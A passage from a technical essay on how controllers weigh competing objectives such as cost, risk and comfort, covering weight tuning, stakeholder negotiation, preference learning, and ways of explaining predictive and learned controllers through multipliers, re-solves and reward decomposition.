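At least one of the outer two is always 5 or less, so the controller never chooses the middle mode. It chooses the free but risky mode when w is just above 0.5 and the safe but expensive one when w is just below 0.5. An operator who asked for a little more safety would therefore get the safest and most expensive mode.

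In *Software-Enabled Solutions for Human-on-the-Loop Autonomous Systems*, Wohlrab illustrates a milder jump with a route-planning robot. Raising the priority of travel time from 0 to 0.2 changes nothing. At 0.3, travel time falls from 50 to 45, while the loss of privacy doubles from 10 to 20.

Other rules can reach the middle mode:

| Rule | Mode chosen (cost, risk) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, unequal weights | (0, 10) or (10, 0) |
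| Strict ranking, risk first | (10, 0) |
| Lowest cost with risk no higher than 7 | (6, 6) |
| Ranking with a threshold: get risk down to 7, then lower the cost | (6, 6) |
| Compute the whole front | People choose from all three |

The two rules with a threshold differ when no mode gets the risk down to 7. The plain limit then has no solution, while the ranking picks the mode with the lowest risk. Mannion and colleagues recommend this kind of ranking for keeping the probability of an accident acceptably low. The ranking is also easy to state in a sentence. However, a small change in a threshold can also cause a jump. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5.9, for example, would move the plant from (6, 6) to (10, 0).

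Computing the whole front leaves the choice to people who can see what they are giving up. But as Hayes and colleagues acknowledge, the front is often large and can take too much computation to be practical. They suggest first narrowing it down using what is already known about people's preferences. Computing the front seems well worth the effort for a slow decision, such as the operating mode for next month, but a controller that acts every 30 seconds still needs a rule for choosing between the options.

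The missing compromise doesn't always matter. A plant that split its time equally between the two outer modes would average 5 for both cost and risk, which is better than the middle mode on both. If only the monthly totals count, a weighted sum loses nothing here by leaving out the middle mode. But if a risk of 10 is unacceptable even for an hour, the plant can't alternate between the outer modes. Designers should write down whether each goal applies on average or on every occasion.

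### Tuning by trial

Most weights come from trial and error. In Knox and colleagues' review, all eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them until the car drove satisfactorily. In the full-length version of their guide, Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process". Engineers see results only for the weights they try, so they may settle for an acceptable result that is far from the best one. For example, researchers tuned a wet clutch controller with a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study of the same task compared several ways of combining speed and torque loss and found better results.

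The process is also hard to control because, as in the hall, doubling a weight doesn't double the result. When the engineer stops, the only recorded reason for the weights may be that they worked.

An experiment with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners suggests that tuning by hand can be unreliable. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked them to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone watched 15 pairs of video clips, knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also got a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. When there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

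Muslimani and colleagues then trained landers with the final weights. Landers from the group with the score touched down on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the group without it. The groups were very small, and the spread in the group without the score is what one would expect if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four's almost never. Participants still needed 44 adjustments on average with the score and 50 without it. But the idea is useful beyond training. Engineers could ask shift operators to choose between pairs of past days and publish how often the controller's weights lead to the same choice, which operators can understand without knowing the weights (for example, "agrees with us on 13 of 15 pairs").

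### Negotiating the weights

Trial and error leaves the decision with engineers. Wohlrab and Garlan propose a procedure that involves everyone with a stake in the system:

1. Each person compares the objectives in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred).
2. Software converts the answers into weights that add up to 1 and checks them for contradictions. Someone who prefers safety to speed and speed to energy, but energy to safety, has to revise the answers.
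3. The software measures how far the participants' rankings agree, from 0 to 1.
4. If they disagree, they explain their reasons anonymously, read each other's and revise their answers. In the third round, anyone who still disagrees states why.
5. The final weights are an average, in which some participants may count for more than others.

In Wohlrab and Garlan's example, someone planning a robot's missions rates safety at 7 against speed and 9 against energy, and rates speed and energy as equal. This gives weights of about 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for speed and energy. Wohlrab and Garlan then apply these weights directly to the expected number of collisions, the number of time steps and the watt-hours used. Avoiding one collision is therefore worth 8 watt-hours, the energy a 10-watt lamp uses in 48 minutes, which is less than anyone who called safety "extremely preferred" would have meant.

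Wohlrab and Garlan say that designers will need to convert each quantity into a score, running from insufficient to good enough, and that methods for this are still to come. Until then, the questions should include amounts, such as "How many watt-hours would you use to avoid one collision in a thousand missions?", because "Is safety more important than energy?" has no usable answer.

Participants can also manipulate the average by misstating their preferences. If two people count equally and want energy weights of 0.6 and 0.2, honest answers give an average of 0.4. The second person can lower it to 0.3 by claiming to want 0. Wohlrab and Garlan recognise this risk but don't solve it. The written reasons may be the most valuable result of the procedure, since they remain useful even if the weights turn out to be wrong.

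### Learning the objective from choices

Some people can't put a price on a collision or a degree but can easily say which of two runs they prefer. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, turn such choices into an objective for model predictive control. Their method looks for a function σ that gives each run a score, with lower scores for better runs. It models the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as

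P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(A) − σ(B)))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score falls below B's. Training adjusts σ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The controller then uses σ as its objective and plans the run with the lowest score, under the same constraints as before.

Krupa and colleagues tested this on a simulation of three masses connected by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest. They formed pairs from 50 simulated runs. Despite the paper's title, no people took part. A formula with hidden weights made every choice, so the choices were always definite and consistent. After 1,000 pairs, the learned objective predicted 99.8 percent of new choices, and a controller using it had an average cost, measured by the hidden formula, only 1.3 percent higher than a controller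 using the formula itself. With 100 pairs, the accuracy was 95 percent and the average cost was 23 percent higher. The accuracy figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, since objectives with random weights already predicted 82.6 percent of the choices.

Readability suffered more than performance. The hidden formula had eight simple weights: 40 for each mass's position, 5 for each velocity and 0.2 for each of the two forces. Anyone who knows the units can see from these weights that position errors matter most. The learned objective had 24 adjustable numbers, and an operator could not read any goals from them. Many tied different quantities together, such as one mass's position and another's velocity. Krupa and colleagues report that the learned objective did not necessarily resemble the hidden formula, even when it controlled the masses almost equally well.

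Designers can avoid much of this by fixing the list of objectives first and letting the method learn only one weight for each. In this test, that would not have worsened the fit, because the hidden formula had the same form. Real preferences may not have that form, and designers then have to choose between a closer fit and an objective that people can check. For a controller that operators must supervise, I would accept a somewhat worse fit. If designers use the more complex objective, they should at least calculate its exchange rates at typical operating points and keep the pairs of runs that people judged.

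### Recording who decided, when and why

However the weights are chosen, anyone who later wants to change them will need to know what they were for. AEMO's schedule is a good model. For each constraint, it lists the current factor, the previous one, the other constraints it must outrank and usually the reason. The first page names the manager who approved the document. In Texas, the state's utility commission must approve both ERCOT's method and the resulting values, so a public body is accountable for the trade-off between overloaded lines and expensive power.

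Such records go out of date quickly. WattClarity's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025) reproduces a notice from AEMO that new factors would apply from 19 September 2025, less than 15 months after the schedule took effect. Each change therefore needs its own entry. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*, a log for Western Australia, has one for 8 a.m. on 30 October 2025. It lists the penalties that changed and the reason, which was to stop the software from breaching certain safety limits.

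For the server hall with the limit, a record could fit on half a page:

| | Limit of 2 °C above target | Weight λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The hall may not get warmer, whatever the energy costs | At 2 °C above target, another degree of cooling is worth up to 1.60 euros an hour |
| Applies | At every moment | At every moment |
| Chosen by | Owner | Control engineer, with the owner's approval |
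| Reason | Condition of the servers' warranty | Estimated cost of extra server faults |
| Objections | None | Shift operators wanted λ = 1.2 |
| If the controller can't comply | Alert the operator | Not applicable |
| Review | When the servers are replaced | When the contract or the estimate of faults changes |

An operator who has raised λ to 1.2 without getting the result they wanted would learn from this record that colleagues once asked for the same change and that the limit comes from the servers' warranty.

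## Explaining one action of a predictive controller

An operator who asks why the hall is 2 °C above target right now is asking about one of the controller's calculations. With a model predictive controller, an engineer can reconstruct that calculation from the solver's results. A record of who set a limit, and why, does not show whether the limit affected the calculation.

### Five steps for the server hall

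For the hall with λ = 1 and the limit d ≤ 2, the reconstruction goes like this:

1. Split the score by objective. At 2 °C above target, energy contributes 6 and discomfort 1.6, for a total of 7.6.
2. List the active constraints. The hall has one, the 2 °C limit.
3. Read its multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable score would improve if the limit gave way slightly. At 2 °C, another degree of warmth saves 2 euros of energy and adds discomfort worth 1.60 euros, so the multiplier is 0.4 euros an hour per degree.
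4. Solve the problem again without the limit. The hall would run at 2.5 °C, with 5 for energy and 2.5 for discomfort, a total of 7.5. This is a counterfactual re-solve.
5. Report what changed, in the operator's units: "The 2 °C limit is holding the temperature. Without it, the hall would be 0.5 °C warmer and cooling would cost 1 euro an hour less."

The figures from step 4 are the ones worth showing, because only differences between options affect the choice. Removing the limit lowers the energy cost by 1 euro and raises discomfort by 0.9 points, which count as 0.90 euros at λ = 1. Energy's 79 percent share of the score in step 1 can be misread as a strong preference for saving energy. If the meter also counted 4 euros an hour for lighting, that share would rise to 86 percent, but the temperature would stay the same.

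The operator needs both numbers. An operator told only that the limit costs 1 euro an hour may press the owner to drop it. By the controller's weights, though, dropping it would save only 10 cents an hour once the extra heat is counted, and that is a low price for keeping the servers' warranty.

The first three steps take almost no extra computation, because solvers already return estimated multipliers, sorted by type of constraint, according to MathWorks' documentation page *Lagrange Multiplier Structures*. Step 4 requires solving the problem a second time. Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, list repeated solving among the obstacles to explaining controllers while they run, but it should rarely be a problem for a controller that acts every five minutes.

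A multiplier can change while the temperature stays the same. When the operator raises λ from 1 to 1.2, the hall stays at 2 °C but the multiplier drops from 0.4 to 0.08, and at λ = 1.25 it reaches zero. If the price of cooling rises to 3 euros a degree instead, the multiplier increases to 1.4. Displaying the multiplier would at least show the operator that the new weight had reached the controller.

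### A price for small changes only

The multiplier is the slope of a curve at one point. If the limit rises by r degrees, the score improves by 0.4r − 0.4r² until r reaches 0.5, and after that the limit no longer matters. Multiplying 0.4 by r leaves out the second term:

| New limit (°C above target) | Improvement according to the multiplier | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
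| 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Tightening goes wrong the other way. A limit of 1.5 °C would worsen the score by 0.3, and the multiplier suggests 0.2.

The errors always have these directions in a convex problem, which roughly means that the score is shaped like a bowl and the set of permitted options has no holes or dents. Cheng, in *CSE203B Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from an inequality. If μ is the multiplier, u the amount by which the limit gives way and p(u) the best achievable score, then

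p(u) ≥ p(0) − μu

The multiplier (many texts write it as λ, which is easy to confuse with a weight) sets an upper bound on the gain from loosening the limit. If that bound is too small to matter, the engineer can skip solving the problem again with a looser limit.

In linear problems, the slope stays constant over a range and then changes abruptly. *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the documentation of another solver, MOSEK, gives an example in which three plants supply four stores and the first plant is at its capacity of 400 units. The software reports a price of 3 per unit for that capacity, valid for cuts of up to 300 units. Solving the example again with a capacity of 401 lowers the cost by only 1, because the freed goods go to a store that was already cheap to supply. A manager who used the reported price to value an extra unit would therefore overestimate it. MOSEK warns that this quick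 analysis can mislead, and offers it only for linear problems without on-off decisions, so for a pump that can only be on or off, engineers need to solve the problem again.

### Several active limits

A chemical plant may have dozens of active limits at once, and somebody has to decide which to relax first. The size of a multiplier depends on the units of its limit, so the limit with the largest multiplier is not necessarily the best choice. For example, the hall's multiplier of 0.4 euros per degree Celsius becomes 0.22 euros per degree Fahrenheit.

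In *Explainable LP-MPC*, Siang and O'Connor (2025) explain the actions of refinery controllers in which a linear optimiser sets targets and a second stage moves the plant towards them. Staff who want to know why the optimiser is cutting the feed often have to search large tables. When a measurement is at an active limit, some valve or flow that still has room to move must hold it there. Siang and O'Connor split each limit's multiplier into contributions from these free inputs, rescale the contributions so that units don't affect them, and match each limit with one input.

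The result is an explanation an operator can follow, such as "steam flow is holding the product's purity at its limit". If the match for steam switches to the pressure drop across the column, the column may be flooding, which would explain why the controller is cutting steam. Siang and O'Connor applied the method to each minute of 200 days of operation of a controller with 30 inputs and 63 measurements. For each input, the three most common matches covered over 99 percent of cases, so a short table could flag anything unusual. One input spent 55.5 percent of the time at its lower limit, which they consider worth investigating.

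However, there is no agreed correct answer to check the matches against. A match can also change when a cost changes, even if the best action stays the same, so operators would see a new reason for an unchanged action.

Duplicate limits cause another problem. Suppose the warranty and the insurance policy both forbid more than 2 °C, and an engineer enters each as a separate constraint. Their multipliers must add up to 0.4, but the solver can split that between them in any way. Removing either limit alone changes nothing, so a test that relaxes one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affects the action. The engineer has to relax both together to see their effect.

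An active limit may also have no effect on the controller's action. If the second hall, with λ = 1.25, had a 2 °C limit, its temperature would be exactly at the limit. The multiplier would be zero and the hall would stay at 2 °C even without the limit, so the right explanation is the weight.

### When the solver finds only a nearby optimum

Suppose the hall can switch to outside air once it is at least 3 °C above target, which saves 2 euros an hour. At 3 °C, energy then costs 2 euros and discomfort is 3.6 points, for a score of 5.6. The multiplier of the 2 °C limit is still 0.4, so the estimated gain from raising the limit to 3 °C is 0.4, but the actual gain is 2. The option to switch makes the problem non-convex, so the multiplier no longer gives an upper bound on the gain from raising the limit.

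The re-solve can also fail. Many solvers improve a starting guess until no small change helps. Such a solver would move from 2 °C to 2.5 °C and stop there, missing the better option at 3 °C. It would stop because the score gets worse again before the outside air becomes available.

These solvers look for a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that link the chosen action to the multipliers. In a convex problem that meets some technical requirements, any such point is the best one overall. Otherwise the guarantee is weaker. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) treats the conditions only as necessary for a local optimum, and only if the active limits are suitably independent of each other.

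Before relaxing the limit, the engineer can solve the original problem again unchanged. If this produces a different action, the solver is unstable at this point, and a change after relaxing the limit is weak evidence that the limit affected the action. To find out what the controller would have done without the limit, the engineer should re-solve from the controller's own starting guess, so the log should include that guess. Finding out what the controller could have done requires trying several starting guesses.

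### Limits that are really penalties

Designers often enforce a limit through a penalty, which makes it a soft limit. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) describes the usual method, in which an extra variable, the slack, measures how far the plan exceeds the limit, and the score includes a penalty on the slack.

Whether a soft limit holds depends on the multiplier a hard limit would have. With a penalty of 1 euro an hour for each degree above 2 °C, the hall stays at 2 °C, because letting it warm further would save only 0.4 euros per degree. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), which uses such penalties to keep vehicles within the road, gives the general rule that a penalty proportional to the excess keeps the limit whenever possible, provided the penalty per degree is above the multiplier. But when cooling costs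 3 euros a degree, the multiplier would be 1.4, and the same penalty lets the hall drift to 2.5 °C, so operators would see the limit hold only while electricity is cheap.

A penalty on the square of the excess never fully enforces the limit. At 10 euros per squared degree, the hall would settle at about 2.02 °C.

Soft limits also undermine step 3. If the penalty is just another term in the score, the solver returns no multiplier for it. With a slack variable and a proportional penalty, the solver does return a multiplier, but it can't exceed the penalty rate. In the hall that has drifted to 2.5 °C, the multiplier would be 1 euro per degree, which is the rate the designers entered. Engineers then have to remove the penalty and see whether the action changes.

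### Why current inputs are not enough

Two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, need no access to the optimisation problem. LIME slightly alters the current inputs many times, records what the controller would do each time, and fits a simple formula that shows which inputs matter most. SHAP compares the action with an average action and divides the difference among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing joint winnings. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) reports that researchers have adapted both tools to controllers, and contrasts them with its own method, which searches for the smallest change in settings that would make a controller meet its specifications.

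The greenhouse controller from Naagarajan and colleagues starts cooling at 22 °C to avoid breaking its 25 °C limit three steps later. A tool that looks only at present readings can attribute the cooling to the current temperature, the humidity or the weather outside, but none of these is the reason. An engineer can find the reason by relaxing the limit three steps ahead and solving the control problem again. If the controller no longer cools now, that future limit caused the present action.

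Adding the forecast to the inputs solves part of the problem, because LIME could then identify the expected sunshine as a reason for the action. It still could not identify the 25 °C limit as a reason, because the limit is the same in every altered copy and LIME detects only the effects of things that vary.

Lee and Mitrai tried to close this gap by including the constraints among the inputs. They solved 10,000 versions of a control problem for a chemical reactor, trained a neural network to predict the solutions, and searched for the parts of the problem that mattered most to the network's prediction. For the first action in a test case, the search gave an importance score of 0.85 to the active limit on how fast the flow could fall, but 0.90 to the inactive limit on how fast it could rise. Lee and Mitrai note that the method explains the network, not the solver. When the solver's list of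 active limits is available, as it was here, engineers should start with that list.

### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Naagarajan and colleagues combine multipliers and re-solves with two other kinds of evidence in a method called Hierarchical Causal Abduction. (Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to its most plausible explanation.)

The first kind of evidence is a map of physical cause and effect, which experts draw. Each arrow shows whether a cause raises or lowers its effect. In a greenhouse, for example, sunshine raises the temperature and ventilation lowers it. Ventilation also lowers humidity, but only if the air outside is drier. The program follows the arrows forward from a forecast to the limits it threatens, and backward from an active limit to its likely causes. Drawing the map takes one to two weeks for each new type of system.

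The second kind comes from the optimisation. For hard limits, the program picks out those whose multipliers exceed a small threshold, such as 0.000001 for a building's temperature, and relaxes the leading one. The greenhouse's comfort ranges are soft, so the program ranks their penalties by how steeply they rise at the current state, then removes them one at a time and re-solves the problem. It usually finds the cause within two or three tries. The ranking is least useful when the cause is in the forecast, because the current state may still be within the comfort ranges.

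The third kind is historical. An algorithm called PCMCI searches three months of data for delayed causal links of up to 12 hours. In the greenhouse, it found that the outdoor temperature affects the heating two hours later. The program counts this link as supporting evidence if the outdoor temperature two hours ago was unusually far from its average.

The program then tests five hypotheses in a fixed order:

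1. A safety limit is active, and relaxing it changes the action and leads to a violation.
2. More than 70 percent of similar actions would break some limit.
3. Taking no action would lead to a violation later.
4. The action saves more than 5 percent compared with a baseline.
5. More than half of the action's usual historical causes are present.

The program tests the hypotheses in order and stops at the first one that passes, which becomes the main reason. Each hypothesis has a preset confidence between 0.82 and 0.95, all above the required 0.5, so the choice among hypotheses that would pass depends only on their order. Finally, the language model GPT-4o turns the findings into a short text. In a test on 16 cases, an explanation took 8.3 seconds on average, including less than one second for the analysis and 7.1 seconds for the call to the language model.

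Testing the hypotheses in a fixed order can hide a trade-off. In the server hall, the 2 °C limit has a positive multiplier, and relaxing it leads to 2.5 °C, so the first hypothesis passes and the program never tests cost. But the price of cooling also matters, because below 1.60 euros a degree the controller would keep the hall under the limit even if the limit were removed. A limit with a positive multiplier nearly always passes the first test. Passing shows that the limit had an effect, which may be as small as 10 cents an hour.

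Naagarajan and colleagues' showcase has a similar problem. Their program explains that the greenhouse turned on its heating early on a cold morning because the temperature would otherwise have fallen to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C. This is much more informative than LIME's explanation, which is that it was cold. But according to the technical appendix, the hard safety limit is 14 °C and 18 °C is the bottom of the growers' preferred range, so the explanation presents a preference as a safety limit. The heating also lowered the controller's total cost by 0.15, far more than the method's threshold for economic significance, 0.0006. A grower who wanted to save energy would conclude from this explanation that there was no choice, even though the temperature could have dropped another 3.5 °C before reaching the safety limit.

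### How well the explanations did

Naagarajan and colleagues tested the method on 176 cases from a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark. The main measure, answer correctness, scores each explanation from 0 to 1 against a reference answer from human annotators.

| | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical plant |
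|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, shared settings | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Best of the other rival methods | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.378 |
| Full method without the physical map | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Full method without historical links | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Full method without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| Full method after calibration | not applicable | 0.894 | 0.880 |

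The full method outscored every rival in every setting, but its lead over LIME shrank from 54 percent in the greenhouse to 14 percent in the chemical plant. Another rival, which infers the controller's objectives from its behaviour, scored 0.354 in the greenhouse. Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of evidence are essential. The results from the greenhouse and the building support this, since removing any one kind lowered the score by roughly a third to a half. In the chemical plant, removing any one kind hardly changed the score, and the method did slightly better without the historical links.

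Calibration more than doubled the scores in the building and the chemical plant. It meant choosing new multiplier thresholds on one part of the data and testing them on another. The shared settings came from the greenhouse, whose comfort ranges have no multipliers, so their poor results elsewhere are not surprising. Naagarajan and colleagues report a score of about 0.88 for the calibrated method, but this excludes the greenhouse because it lacks those multipliers. An engineer who installs such a system should expect to calibrate it for each plant and not count on a score of 0.88 where most limits are soft.

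The published results also include columns for faithfulness (F) and relevance (R). Faithfulness is the share of an explanation's statements that the current state or the multipliers support. The paper gives no formula for relevance, so the R values are hard to interpret. With the shared settings, the full method's faithfulness was 0.312 in the greenhouse, 0.092 in the chemical plant and 0.000 in the building.

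Naagarajan and colleagues defend low values of F by arguing that a forecast can be the true reason for an action without appearing in any current reading. This is a fair point about the measure, but it doesn't fully explain a zero. Multipliers count as support, and the building has hard limits, so a correct statement about an active limit should have raised F. The badly chosen thresholds may have kept the program from recognising active limits. Calibration might have fixed that, but the calibrated results include only answer correctness. A high F doesn't guarantee quality either, since one rival scored 1.000 in the building but only 0.194 on answer correctness.

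Neither measure establishes fidelity, which is how well the explanations match what the controller actually computes. Answer correctness measures agreement with the annotators, who may be wrong about the controller. A more direct test would be to relax the limit cited in each explanation and count how often the action changes. The program already does this for many of its explanations, so the count would take little work to publish.

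GPT-4o also seems to contribute more than wording. On 67 greenhouse cases, the first cause in the text matched the experts' answer 71 percent of the time with a fixed template and 90 percent of the time with GPT-4o.

Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) gave the explanations middling ratings, averaging 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5. They agreed little with each other, scoring 0.26 on clarity and 0.12 on accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were more consistent in direct comparisons, preferring the method to LIME 68 percent of the time for identifying the cause and 62 percent of the time for usefulness in a live control room.

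The method's most serious weakness is that it sometimes describes actions based on forecasts, which it is meant to explain, as reactions to current conditions. The rate of this error reaches 45 percent in the greenhouse, 30 percent in the chemical plant and 15 percent in the building. In a typical case, the controller starts heating before sunrise because of a temperature it predicts two or three hours ahead, but the explanation cites the current lack of sunlight. Naagarajan and colleagues attribute the error to the historical evidence, which favours changes that have already happened and contains too few rare events, such as a cold snap that comes once a month.

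## Finding the trade-off inside a learned controller

A learned controller doesn't solve an optimisation problem while it runs, so it produces no multipliers, and an engineer can't relax a limit and solve again. That rules out methods such as Hierarchical Causal Abduction. Engineers can still split the controller's forecasts by objective, work back from its behaviour to a set of weights, retrain it without one of its habits, or imitate it with a simpler model. All four methods can produce convincing but wrong explanations.

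### Splitting the forecast by objective

Many learned controllers compare actions by Q(s, a), their forecast of total future reward, and this total hides the trade-off. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed learning a separate Q for each objective, so that

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Suppose a cooling controller has to choose between actions A and B. All its rewards are costs with a minus sign, and its forecasts are:

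| | Energy | Comfort | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −4 | −3 | −1 | −8 |
| Action B | −6 | −2 | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| A's lead over B | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The controller picks A, and the bottom row explains why. With ten objectives such a row gets hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. A has only one, which is 1 point of comfort.
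2. Take its advantages, from the largest down, until they add up to more than that. Energy alone gives 2, so the list ends there.
3. Add the fewest disadvantages that show why the list needs every advantage on it. Here that is comfort.

An operator would read that A saves enough energy to make up for the loss of comfort. Lower wear also favours A, but the choice doesn't depend on it.

These numbers already include the weights. Comfort would have to count 2.5 times as much as it does now for B to equal A. However, the forecasts assume the controller keeps its present policy after this action. If engineers retrained it with a heavier weight on comfort, it would also act differently later, and all three columns would change.

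### Forecasts of a future that will not happen

During training, the software updates each forecast by adding the reward just received to the forecast for the next state. The designer must choose which action to assume in that next state, and a bad choice makes the parts misleading.

HRA, an older training method, forecasts each objective as if the next action will be the best one for that objective alone. In the server hall, the energy part would forecast as if the cooling stays off from the next hour on, and the discomfort part as if the cooling runs at full power. Their combined forecast for future hours would be a score of 0, but the best score the hall can achieve with λ = 1 and no limit is 7.5.

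Juozapaitis and colleagues found a controller making this mistake in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. It stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, but the forecast for any other move included both the treasure and some gold, as if the controller could collect both.

Another method, SARSA, bases its forecasts on the next action the controller takes in training, which is sometimes a random move made to explore, so the forecasts describe a controller that still sometimes acts at random. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method, drQ, updates every part using the action with the best total. They prove that the parts become correct if the controller stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so those need to be checked.

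### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations on 124 people without AI training. Participants watched a controller play a simple strategy game with six types of reward. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted what it would attack and then saw its choice. One group got no explanation, one got bar charts of the controller's forecasts for each type of reward, one got maps highlighting what those forecasts were most sensitive to, and one got both. At the end, all participants described how the controller made decisions.

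People with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people with neither. Across all four groups, those who saw bars also did better than those who didn't. The bars also exposed a fault in the controller. It never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no other option, but its forecasts often included large penalties for hitting friendly units, even when it was attacking enemies. The cause was SARSA training, in which it had sometimes hit friendly units at random. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

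Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. At another, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. That decision depended on the controller's own health, which was not one of the six reward types. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

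Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked more directly which of two goals a controller gives more weight to. In two online experiments, 127 people judged simulated drivers on a highway and 159 judged controllers playing Pacman. Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied the scenes, showing either typical moments or moments when the choice of action mattered most.

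The bars improved accuracy in both experiments. Showing decisive moments clearly helped only in Pacman, and only among people who didn't see the bars. One of the drivers earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw its decisive moments with bars ranked its goals correctly 55 percent of the time, versus 26 percent for those who saw the same moments on video. Confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, so a survey of those opinions alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

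The experiments probably overstate how much the bars help, though. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well, since the chart comes close to displaying the answer. In Pacman, the researchers decided what each controller preferred by watching its games and its Q-values, which are the same numbers that the bars show. They could not have worked this out from the weights alone. A controller with equal weights went mainly for normal pills, worth 1 point each, although power pills were worth 5 and ghosts at least 20, because the maze contains so many normal pills. Septon and colleagues also trained their controllers with HRA, so the bars correctly showed the numbers behind each choice, but not necessarily the rewards that would follow.

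A year later, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined the bars with a video of an alternative. The video shows the car's actual manoeuvre next to what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for seven steps. Participants again judged which goals mattered more to each driver:

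| Explanation | Correct answers, 115 people who saw one type each | Correct answers, 49 people who saw several types |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and video of the alternative | 64% | 63% |
| Bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Video of the actual behaviour only | 31% | not tested |

People given the combination clearly did best, although they still got more than a third of the answers wrong. Of the 49 people who could compare the explanations, 26 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the video of the alternative first, even though it had led to the fewest correct answers. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination was too much to take in.

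All three studies used games or simulated driving, and none tested professional plant operators. The studies support using reward bars to show what a controller is aiming for. The evidence that the bars help people predict its next action is much weaker.

### From games to a process plant

Researchers have since extended the method. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies it to robots that choose where to act in a camera image. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the forecast by time instead of by objective, which shows when rewards are predicted to arrive. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adapts the method to actor-critic training, in which one network chooses the action and another forecasts its value. This matters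 for control because many actor-critic controllers can set a fan to any speed instead of picking from a short list.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the version closest to a control room. Its test case is a simulation of four connected water tanks, in which a learned controller sets two pumps to keep the lower two tanks at their target levels. A language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it as separate terms. A simulator then runs the trained controller forward from the present state, and adding up each term gives a forecast broken down by objective and time. The controller needs no retraining, and the simulation follows its real policy, which avoids the problem with HRA. However, the quality of the forecast depends on the quality of the simulator.

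Users can also ask what would happen if the controller behaved differently for a while. This matters in slow systems, where changing a single command may have no visible effect. In one example, the level in the first tank initially moves away from its target, and the user asks what the opposite pumping behaviour would do. The simulation shows that it would correct the first tank at once but worsen the same problem in the second, making control poorer overall. An operator could understand this trade-off without knowing anything about Q.

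The forecast doesn't reach far, however. Each step lasts 20 seconds and counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so an error just over seven minutes ahead counts only a tenth as much as an error now. A display should state this limit, or operators may take the bars for a forecast of the whole shift.

Kim and colleagues report that the language model GPT-4.1 picked the right type of analysis for about 97 percent of 90 test questions. This measures how well the program understands questions, not whether its answers are true. They checked the explanations on a few examples, and no operators took part.

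### Working back from behaviour to weights

Sometimes a supplier delivers a controller without its reward function or its forecasts, and the buyer can only watch what it does. Inverse optimal control looks for the objectives and weights that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, do this for one operating point at a time:

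1. Record many runs that start near the operating point.
2. Describe how the plant responds to commands with a linear model, fitted to recorded data if nobody has one.
3. Assume that the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort.
4. Search for the weights with which an optimal controller would come closest to the recorded runs.
5. Compare the weights with each other. Only their ratios matter, because doubling all of them leaves the behaviour unchanged.

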